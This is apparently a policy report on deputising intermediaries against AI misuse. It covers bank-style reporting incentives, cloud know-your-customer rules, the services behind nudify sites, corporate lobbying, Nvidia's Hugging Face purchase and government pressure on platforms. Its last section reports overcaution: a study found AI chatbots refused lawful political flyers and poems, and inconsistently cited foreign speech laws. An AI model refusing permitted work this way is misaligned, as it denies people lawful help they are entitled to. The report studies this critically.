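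A country rule is easier for providers to follow than a rule about misuse, because they only need to know where a customer is and who owns it, not what its software does. The doubtful cases are customers such as a start-up in Singapore with a Chinese investor. If the start-up spends little and a mistake could mean a large penalty, a provider may refuse it even though the rule would allow the sale. The rule is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to say how often this happens.

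### How higher penalties can make reports useless

Banks have had similar duties for decades. They must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity to the government. In the United States, a bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report, and the law largely protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. American financial companies file millions of these reports a year.

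A bank has a reason to report too much, because it can be fined for missing a criminal but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that knows more about its customers than the government does. The government uses the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. As the fine for a missed report rises, the bank reports transactions that are less suspicious, and each report becomes less useful for identifying criminals.

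Suppose a bank handles 100 payments that each have a 50 per cent chance of being laundered money, 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance and 100,000 with a 0.05 per cent chance. Each group contains about 50 laundered payments. Filing a report costs the bank $20, so the bank reports a payment if the expected penalty for not reporting it is more than $20. The reports all look alike to investigators, who have time to check 100 of them.

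| Expected penalty for missing one laundered payment | Reports filed | Share that concern laundered money | Laundered payments found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $1,000 | 1,100 | about 9% | about 9 |
| $100,000 | 101,100 | about 0.15% | fewer than 1 |

At the highest penalty, the bank reports every payment it handles, including all the laundered ones. Investigators find almost none of the laundered payments, because the reports no longer show which 100 payments looked worst to the bank. A bank that fears a penalty can therefore weaken enforcement by reporting everything, even though it is obeying the law, whereas a host that deletes lawful pictures out of the same fear at least removes the unlawful ones too.

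In this example, a lower penalty or a fee for each report would reduce over-reporting. With a fee of about $20,000 and a penalty of $100,000, the bank would go back to reporting only the 100 most suspicious payments.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reports look alike. If the bank ranked its reports from most to least suspicious, investigators could start at the top. They can also search old reports by name once they have a suspect, so a report that nobody read when it arrived may be useful three years later.

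### What happened in Europe

The evidence on whether banks over-report is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, compared countries that had switched from fixed rules, such as reporting every payment above a certain sum, to asking banks to judge the risk themselves. Governments had hoped the switch would bring fewer and better reports, but in most countries the number of reports rose and their quality fell because banks feared penalties for failing to report. The Netherlands avoided this, so a duty to report does not always lead to over-reporting.

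Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in banks' reporting after an inspection with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action. The additional reports included higher-quality ones, which would not have happened if the banks had only been protecting themselves.

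The two findings may be compatible. An inspector can read a bank's reports and criticise the bad ones, whereas a fine for a missed report only encourages the bank to file more. Takáts's warning is about excessive fines, which the Italian study does not test. The study does suggest that a government that wants useful reports from cloud providers should send inspectors to read them.

Banks can also avoid the risk by closing accounts. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns a bank $2,000 a year, but checking its customers properly costs the bank $3,000. The bank loses money on the account even if the owner is honest, so it closes the account and probably those of similar businesses. Bankers call this de-risking. It is the banking equivalent of deleting a whole category of models, and it can happen without any fine if the checks cost enough.

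Cloud providers would be most likely to turn away customers who spend little and are hard to verify, such as a student in Nairobi who rents a chip for $50 a month. If verifying her documents costs $100, a provider would need at least two months of her payments to recover the money, and longer after paying for electricity and hardware. The provider might find it simpler to stop accepting individuals from her country.

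### How far cloud providers resemble banks

Customer checks should work better for the largest AI developers than they do in banking. A bank has to find a few criminals among millions of account holders. Very few customers rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, so a cloud provider could investigate each one thoroughly, and regulators could read every report. If the rule also set the reporting threshold at a fixed number of operations, providers would have little reason to report smaller jobs. The flood of reports that Takáts describes is therefore unlikely among these customers. A vaguer duty to report anything that might help a hacker would be much more likely to cause one, because it would cover ordinary customers.

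Money launderers split large payments into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit, and AI developers could similarly divide a training run among several cloud providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so staying below a limit set just above today's models would require more than ten suitable providers, and few exist. Developers may eventually find more efficient ways to train models, which would make evasion easier.

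Banks know from long experience what money laundering looks like, such as a series of cash deposits just below the reporting limit. Cloud providers have a fairly good description of a large training run, in which thousands of chips work steadily for weeks with little internet traffic. They have no comparable description of misuse, since a chip generating fake nudes may draw as much power as one generating furniture advertisements. Training methods also change, so the signs of a large training run may soon be out of date.

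Because the cloud market is concentrated, a big AI company that loses its provider has few others to turn to, so a mistaken suspension could stop its work for months. By contrast, a customer who rents a single chip can switch to one of many small providers or buy a graphics card.

Providers also have more to lose from upsetting a large customer. In the earlier calculation, a host left a model up because it earned more from the model than it expected to pay in penalties. A provider has a much stronger reason to keep a developer that spends $100 million a year on computing. Some providers have also invested in the AI companies that rent from them, as Amazon has in Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Fines may therefore lead a provider to drop the student in Nairobi and leave the largest developers alone.

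### The services behind nudify websites

Two counts show how often mainstream companies serve websites that make fake nudes. In 2025, Lakatos reviewed 85 such sites by hand for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Their source code suggested that Amazon and Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* checked ten of the largest sites later that year and found Cloudflare on five and Google sign-in on six. Traffic to the ten had risen by 4 per cent in six months.

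*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harm, covers 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare served 104 of them and Vercel, a web-hosting company, served 28, so nearly three-quarters of the sites depended on one of these two companies. The share for Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025 was almost the same, but the samples and companies differ, so the similarity does not show that dependence on large providers stayed the same.

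ISD found no indication that these companies knew what they were serving. That matters for liability under a law like California's AB 621, which covers companies that knowingly help. But not knowing is a weaker excuse for doing nothing, since the researchers found the sites with ordinary web searches. Cloudflare's staff could do the same without opening anyone's private data, because these sites advertise what they do.

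A nudify website is therefore much easier to judge than a rented chip, and refusing to serve one that calls itself an "undressing" tool puts little lawful material at risk. But ISD also counted general image editors and face-swapping sites that lacked safeguards, so if Cloudflare dropped all 181, it would cut off some sites that many people use for other things.

Losing Cloudflare or Vercel would also not necessarily stop anyone from making the pictures. Those companies deliver the web pages, while the image model may run on chips rented from another company, and neither count shows who supplies those chips. A site that lost Cloudflare would be slower and easier to attack, but its owner could move it to another provider. ISD says the software behind most of these sites makes moving quick, so it recommends that providers act together.

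Google could withdraw its sign-in button from one site without affecting that site's other services or any other site. This is the most precise of these measures but probably the weakest, because the site's owner can ask users for an email address instead.

Customer checks would help with owners who hide behind several sites, because a provider that knew the real owner could close all of that person's accounts at once. ISD examined 28 of the sites and found at least 12 groups that seemed to share an operator, judging by matching website icons. It also used shared internet addresses as evidence, which is less reliable because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same address.

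But a bad customer may have genuine documents. One of the busiest sites belonged to a company with registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service invoked Estonian law. A provider that asked for proof of identity would have received a valid English company registration. To learn more, it would have had to ask who owned the company and look at the website.

### Losing a provider without an appeal

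Outsiders may learn little about why a provider drops a customer. In the best-known closure, the deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down in 2025 without naming the provider it had lost, and nobody has confirmed whether a new law, a complaint or the provider's own staff prompted the decision. Few people would defend that site, but a lawful business cut off in the same way might know just as little about the reason.

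Such a business would have few ways to object. The 2024 draft rule would at least have required an investigation before the government ordered an account closed. Heim and colleagues want any wider system of enforcement through cloud providers to include an appeal and a chance to correct the problem. When a provider acts on its own terms, an American customer usually has only the rights in its contract. In the EU, a business should learn why a provider removed its website, because the Digital Services Act requires providers to give reasons. The explanation may help the business win its account back, but by then its customers will have found the site offline.

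## Documentary evidence of capture and government pressure

Legislation leaves a better record than a cloud provider's decision to drop a customer, because bills go through drafts, lobbyists register and witnesses testify in public. Officials who pressure a company also sometimes boast about it. Critics of deputizing intermediaries use this record to argue that companies or officials use enforcement for their own purposes. Their argument usually combines four claims that need different evidence.

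| Claim | What would prove it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firms write the rules they enforce | A company asks for a change, and the next draft adopts it and lowers the company's costs | Weak for statutes |
| Firms push duties onto rivals | A company proposes a duty that another company would carry, and a legislature adopts it | Strong for age checks, thin for AI misuse |
| Compliance costs shut out small competitors | Small firms lose ground after a rule starts, compared with similar firms it doesn't cover | Moderate for privacy law, none yet for model hosts |
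| Officials use firms to do what the law would not let them do directly | An official makes a threat, and a company acts because of it | Strong in a few cases, unknown overall |

### Endorsing a rule and writing it

Platforms in the EU attribute nearly all their removals to their own terms, so in that sense companies write the rules they enforce. The more serious claim is that they also write the statutes.

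The TAKE IT DOWN Act might look like an example of capture, since Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and X all endorsed it before it passed. Large platforms already have weekend moderators and software that finds copies, so a 48-hour deadline adds little to their costs. The Act also protects good-faith removals and has no counter-notice procedure, both of which suit the platforms.

But an endorsement shows only that a company found the text acceptable. Victims' families had asked for a federal law, and they had their own reasons to oppose a counter-notice. Showing capture would require a company's request for one of these provisions and a later draft that granted it. Lobbying disclosures don't provide that evidence, because American forms name the bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to say which side it took. Meta's filing, reproduced by the data site Quiver Quantitative, lists the Act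 alongside Section 230 and "manipulated media".

X backed this federal deadline but sued to block California's election-deepfake law, and xAI sued over Minnesota's nudification ban. These positions may reflect self-interest, since the federal Act only requires X to delete pictures after a complaint, while Minnesota's law applies to the tool that makes them. But a person can also sincerely believe that intimate images should come down faster than political parody.

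California's AB 853 uses the word "knowingly", which may spare a model host from testing every upload. Companies had good reason to want that word, but legislators worried about small sites would have wanted it too, and a lawyer might have advised including it anyway because of *Smith v. California*. California's legislative committees publish the names of a bill's supporters and opponents, but these lists don't show who proposed a particular word.

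### Meta, Apple and Google on who should check ages

Meta's campaign over age checks is much better documented. It concerns children's access to apps in general, not AI misuse, but legislators dealing with nudify apps must also decide which company in a chain should carry a duty.

In 2024 Kim Carver, a Louisiana state representative, was working on a bill to make social platforms check their users' ages. The bill did not originally mention Apple. When Carver spoke with technology companies, a Meta lobbyist argued that Apple's and Google's app stores should have to flag minors, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta lobbied for child safety bill to blame Apple* (2024). LexisNexis' *New Front in Fight Over Social Media Age Gating* reports that Carver added this requirement to the bill, but legislators removed it after Apple lobbied against it.

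Carver returned in 2025 with HB 570, which at first put the duty only on app stores. A store would have to check each user's age, get a parent's approval for a minor's downloads, and send each app the user's age group, one of four. Government Technology's *Louisiana Bill Would Require Age Verification on Apps* reports that Meta had advocated this kind of law since 2023 and sent a director, Nicole Lopez, to testify for the bill. Google's Kareem Ghanem replied that stores would have to share far more data than child safety requires. For example, he said, the app that opened his garage door did not need his age. He also argued that the bill would change nothing on Instagram.

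Some of the advocacy came from groups whose funding was hard to trace. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* reports that the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for these laws, wrote the model text behind the federal App Store Accountability Act. Three people familiar with the funding said Meta helps pay for the alliance, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). Meta acknowledged working with the group but did not directly answer questions about funding. When Louisiana senator John Morris asked the alliance's director whether technology companies funded it, she said she wasn't comfortable answering, according to Privacy Daily's *Louisiana App Store Bill Draws Contentious Debate at Senate Markup* (2025).

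Apple used similar methods. It pays for a large part of the App Association's budget, and the association ran advertisements claiming that pornography websites backed the bills. The adult industry's main lobby denied this. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, also reportedly called the governor of Texas to ask him to veto that state's law. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) later listed a poll from the alliance and a letter from the App Association among the submissions for a December 2025 hearing, without mentioning who funds either group.

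This is good evidence that Meta tried to shift the duty to check users' ages onto Apple and Google. The effort had mixed success. By July 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had required app stores to check ages, and legislators in 20 states had introduced similar proposals with Meta's backing. Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025) quotes a joint statement in which Meta, X and Snap applauded Texas. But since 2024 at least eight states had passed laws requiring social platforms to check ages. In Louisiana, Morris had the Senate committee extend HB 570 to app developers. The Louisiana Legislature's *Conference Committee Report* (2025) then made stores and developers "separately responsible" for the age data they choose to rely on, so Meta can't simply blame Apple if Meta relies on bad data.

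No comparable record shows a company steering a duty about deepfakes or AI models towards a rival. Companies still have an incentive to do so, since each one in the classmate's case could plausibly say that another was better placed to stop the man.

### When a company's involvement is useful

Legislators need companies' help to write rules that work. Few legislators know whether a LoRA counts as an AI system, or that developers can switch on a hidden feature after an app store has reviewed their app. A legislature that refused to hear from engineers might require something impossible.

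Having app stores check ages could be a good idea even if the proposal serves Meta's interests. Carver argued that the stores already hold the information they would need, and Lopez pointed out that they already ask parents to approve purchases. For a teenager with 40 apps, one check at the store could replace 40 separate checks, each of which might require a copy of an identity document. That is a real advantage whether or not Meta pays the people who mention it. Thayer (2025), in *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*, argues for store checks while doubting that technology companies will offer genuine solutions of their own.

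Thayer told Bloomberg's reporter that bills fail when the big technology companies are united and that good things happen when they fight. Events in Louisiana partly support this. Google had a reason to point out what the first version of the bill didn't cover, and Morris responded by broadening it, which he might not have done if only Meta had testified.

However, rivalry between companies protects the public only when some company shares the public's interest. A photographer whose lawful nude portrait a platform removes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no large company on her side, because a counter-notice procedure would cost every platform money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Congress for changes on behalf of people like her, but Congress did not make them. This outcome is closer to capture than anything Meta said in Louisiana, though victims' groups had an honest reason to want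 it too.

### Small vendors under Europe's privacy law

The best measurement of how compliance costs affect small firms comes from a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors' code more than 27,000 popular websites used for purposes such as advertising and counting visitors. Under the law, a website could be liable for what these vendors did with personal data.

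In the week after the law took effect, websites used about 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by about 17 per cent. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four vendors are equal in size, the sum of their squared market shares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one grows to 43 per cent and the others shrink to 19 per cent each, the sum rises by 17 per cent, to about 0.293. In the real market, companies owned by Google and Facebook made most of the gains in market share.

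Overall, this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted for advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely. If fear of enforcement drives concentration, the 48-hour deadline may have little lasting effect on the market, because the FTC has yet to fine a platform over it.

The result applies best to intermediaries that choose whom to serve. Websites dropped small advertising vendors because checking them cost more than their code was worth. A cloud provider could drop a student for the same reason, and an app store could turn away a small developer. The study is weaker evidence about small model hosts, because it measured which vendors websites kept, not whether small websites survived.

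For a host, staffing may matter more than legal advice. India's two-hour limit for removing intimate images requires someone to be on duty 168 hours a week, which takes just over four full-time employees. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. A 48-hour limit is much easier to meet because one person can check for complaints each day. Unlike NetzDG, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not exempt smaller networks.

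People who upload models have so far shown little sign of struggling with Europe's AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face, a million discussions and 73 million descriptions of changes. Just over 1,500 mentioned the Act. Many of the pages that did only stated who was responsible for compliance, and some assigned that responsibility to whoever used the model next, so small developers evidently pass duties along too. But the search could not find people who decided against publishing a model, and much of the Act does not apply to most open models.

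### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. This is the largest change in the market for model hosting, and it has no obvious connection to compliance costs. In Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Huang (2026), writes that the site has more than three million models and 18 million users, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached him.

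Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that regulators still had to clear the purchase. Justice Department officials are asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and hurt its rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Their questions are about competition, but the answers also matter for moderation.

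A chip seller gains when people run models, even if the host earns nothing from them. In the earlier example, a host that expected to pay $531 in penalties would delete an unlawful model that earned it $100. If the model also led two people to buy graphics cards, and the host's owner made $300 on each, keeping it would be worth $700, more than the expected penalties, so it would stay up. Nvidia's managers would hardly notice $600, but they might notice if a stricter policy on image models reduced demand for chips among all the site's users.

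Other incentives favour caution. A wealthy owner is a more attractive target for lawsuits, and Britain's planned revenue-based fines would be far larger if regulators counted Nvidia's revenue as well as Hugging Face's. Nvidia could also easily pay for the testing that a small host can't afford.

Favouritism would be harder to detect than carelessness. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face and would be judging its competitors' models as well as its own. Suppose two image models can make fake nudes equally well, and staff put only the one designed for a rival's chips behind a login. They could cite safety, and if the rule were vague, outsiders couldn't easily prove them wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hugging Face's latest funding round, so chipmakers already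 had a stake in the company, but no single one was in charge.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone's models and will not require Nvidia's chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises, finds three of four such pledges in Nvidia's securities filing and attributes the one about not requiring its chips to Huang alone. He left his post on November 12 and returned on December 1. The page proposes checking a year after the sale whether people can still share models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. Researchers could also compare how often Hugging Face removes or restricts similar models from Nvidia and from its rivals.

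### Threats, persuasion and the Supreme Court

American officials may criticise a company and ask it to remove something, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it into suppressing protected speech. Three Supreme Court cases show how hard it can be to prove which they did.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards. One distributor pulled the listed books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though no official had issued a formal order. The publishers sued rather than the distributor, as the theory of collateral censorship would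 predict, since the distributor could sell other books.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easier on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion, considering both Vullo's power over the insurer and what she had said. An appeals court later held that she was immune from the claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The Supreme Court's reasoning would also cover an official who pressured a card processor to cut off a model host, though nobody has shown that this happened to Civitai.

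In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The Court found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun tightening their rules before much of the pressure, so the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that officials were likely to cause more removals.

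*Murthy* is weak evidence that jawboning is rare, because platforms usually record deletions made under government pressure as enforcement of their own terms, and users can't find the evidence of pressure that a court requires.

### Gemma and ICEBlock

Two American cases from 2025 are easier to trace because the officials acted in public. At an October Senate hearing about officials pressing technology companies to silence Americans, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. A Google executive explained that language models sometimes generate false information. She answered, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Mchangama, who opposes this kind of pressure, writes that Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day.

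The timing suggests that the complaint caused the withdrawal, but doesn't establish coercion. A single senator can't fine Google, and a false accusation of a crime may be unlawful in any case. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. It removed the model from its AI Studio website but left it available to developers, and anyone with the weights could still run it. But consumers lost access to the whole model, even for requests unrelated to the senator.

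The evidence in the ICEBlock case is stronger. ICEBlock was a free iPhone app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents. It did not depend on AI, but Apple, which removed it from the App Store, also decides which AI apps iPhone owners can get there. On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding" the app's removal and that Apple had complied. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. Officials argued that such apps put agents in danger, and a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas the week before.

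Bondi leads a department that can prosecute people and sue companies, and she had earlier publicly warned the developer that he had "better watch out". She also took credit for the removal, which provides much of the evidence of causation that the users in *Murthy* lacked. Reporting where officers are working in public is generally lawful in the United States, so an official appears to have used an app store to suppress lawful speech. The developer sued in December 2025. Apple had little reason to resist, because it earns no commission on a free app, whereas it takes a share of what customers pay inside nudify apps.

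### Chatbots and repressive governments

Pressure might also affect what an AI model will write. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones.

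The researchers sent their requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the refusals extended well beyond the countries that restrict such criticism. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce material that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting the monarch. Printing that flyer in Australia would ordinarily have been legal.

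The Board says it cannot determine the cause. Companies may have restricted their models deliberately, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data or from general training to avoid risky requests. When asked whether people should protest against a restrictive government, the models often mentioned the danger to protesters, which suggests clumsy caution at least as much as deference to a regime. Refusals did not differ significantly when the researchers asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems.

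The models' explanations don't settle the matter either. Some refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote such flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board also used few prompts and notes that models change often.

The study found a restriction on lawful speech but did not identify any official who had asked for it. The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output, which would help show whether any official did. Where a developer has published a model's weights from before and after the final training, researchers can already give both versions the same prompts and see at which stage the restriction appears.
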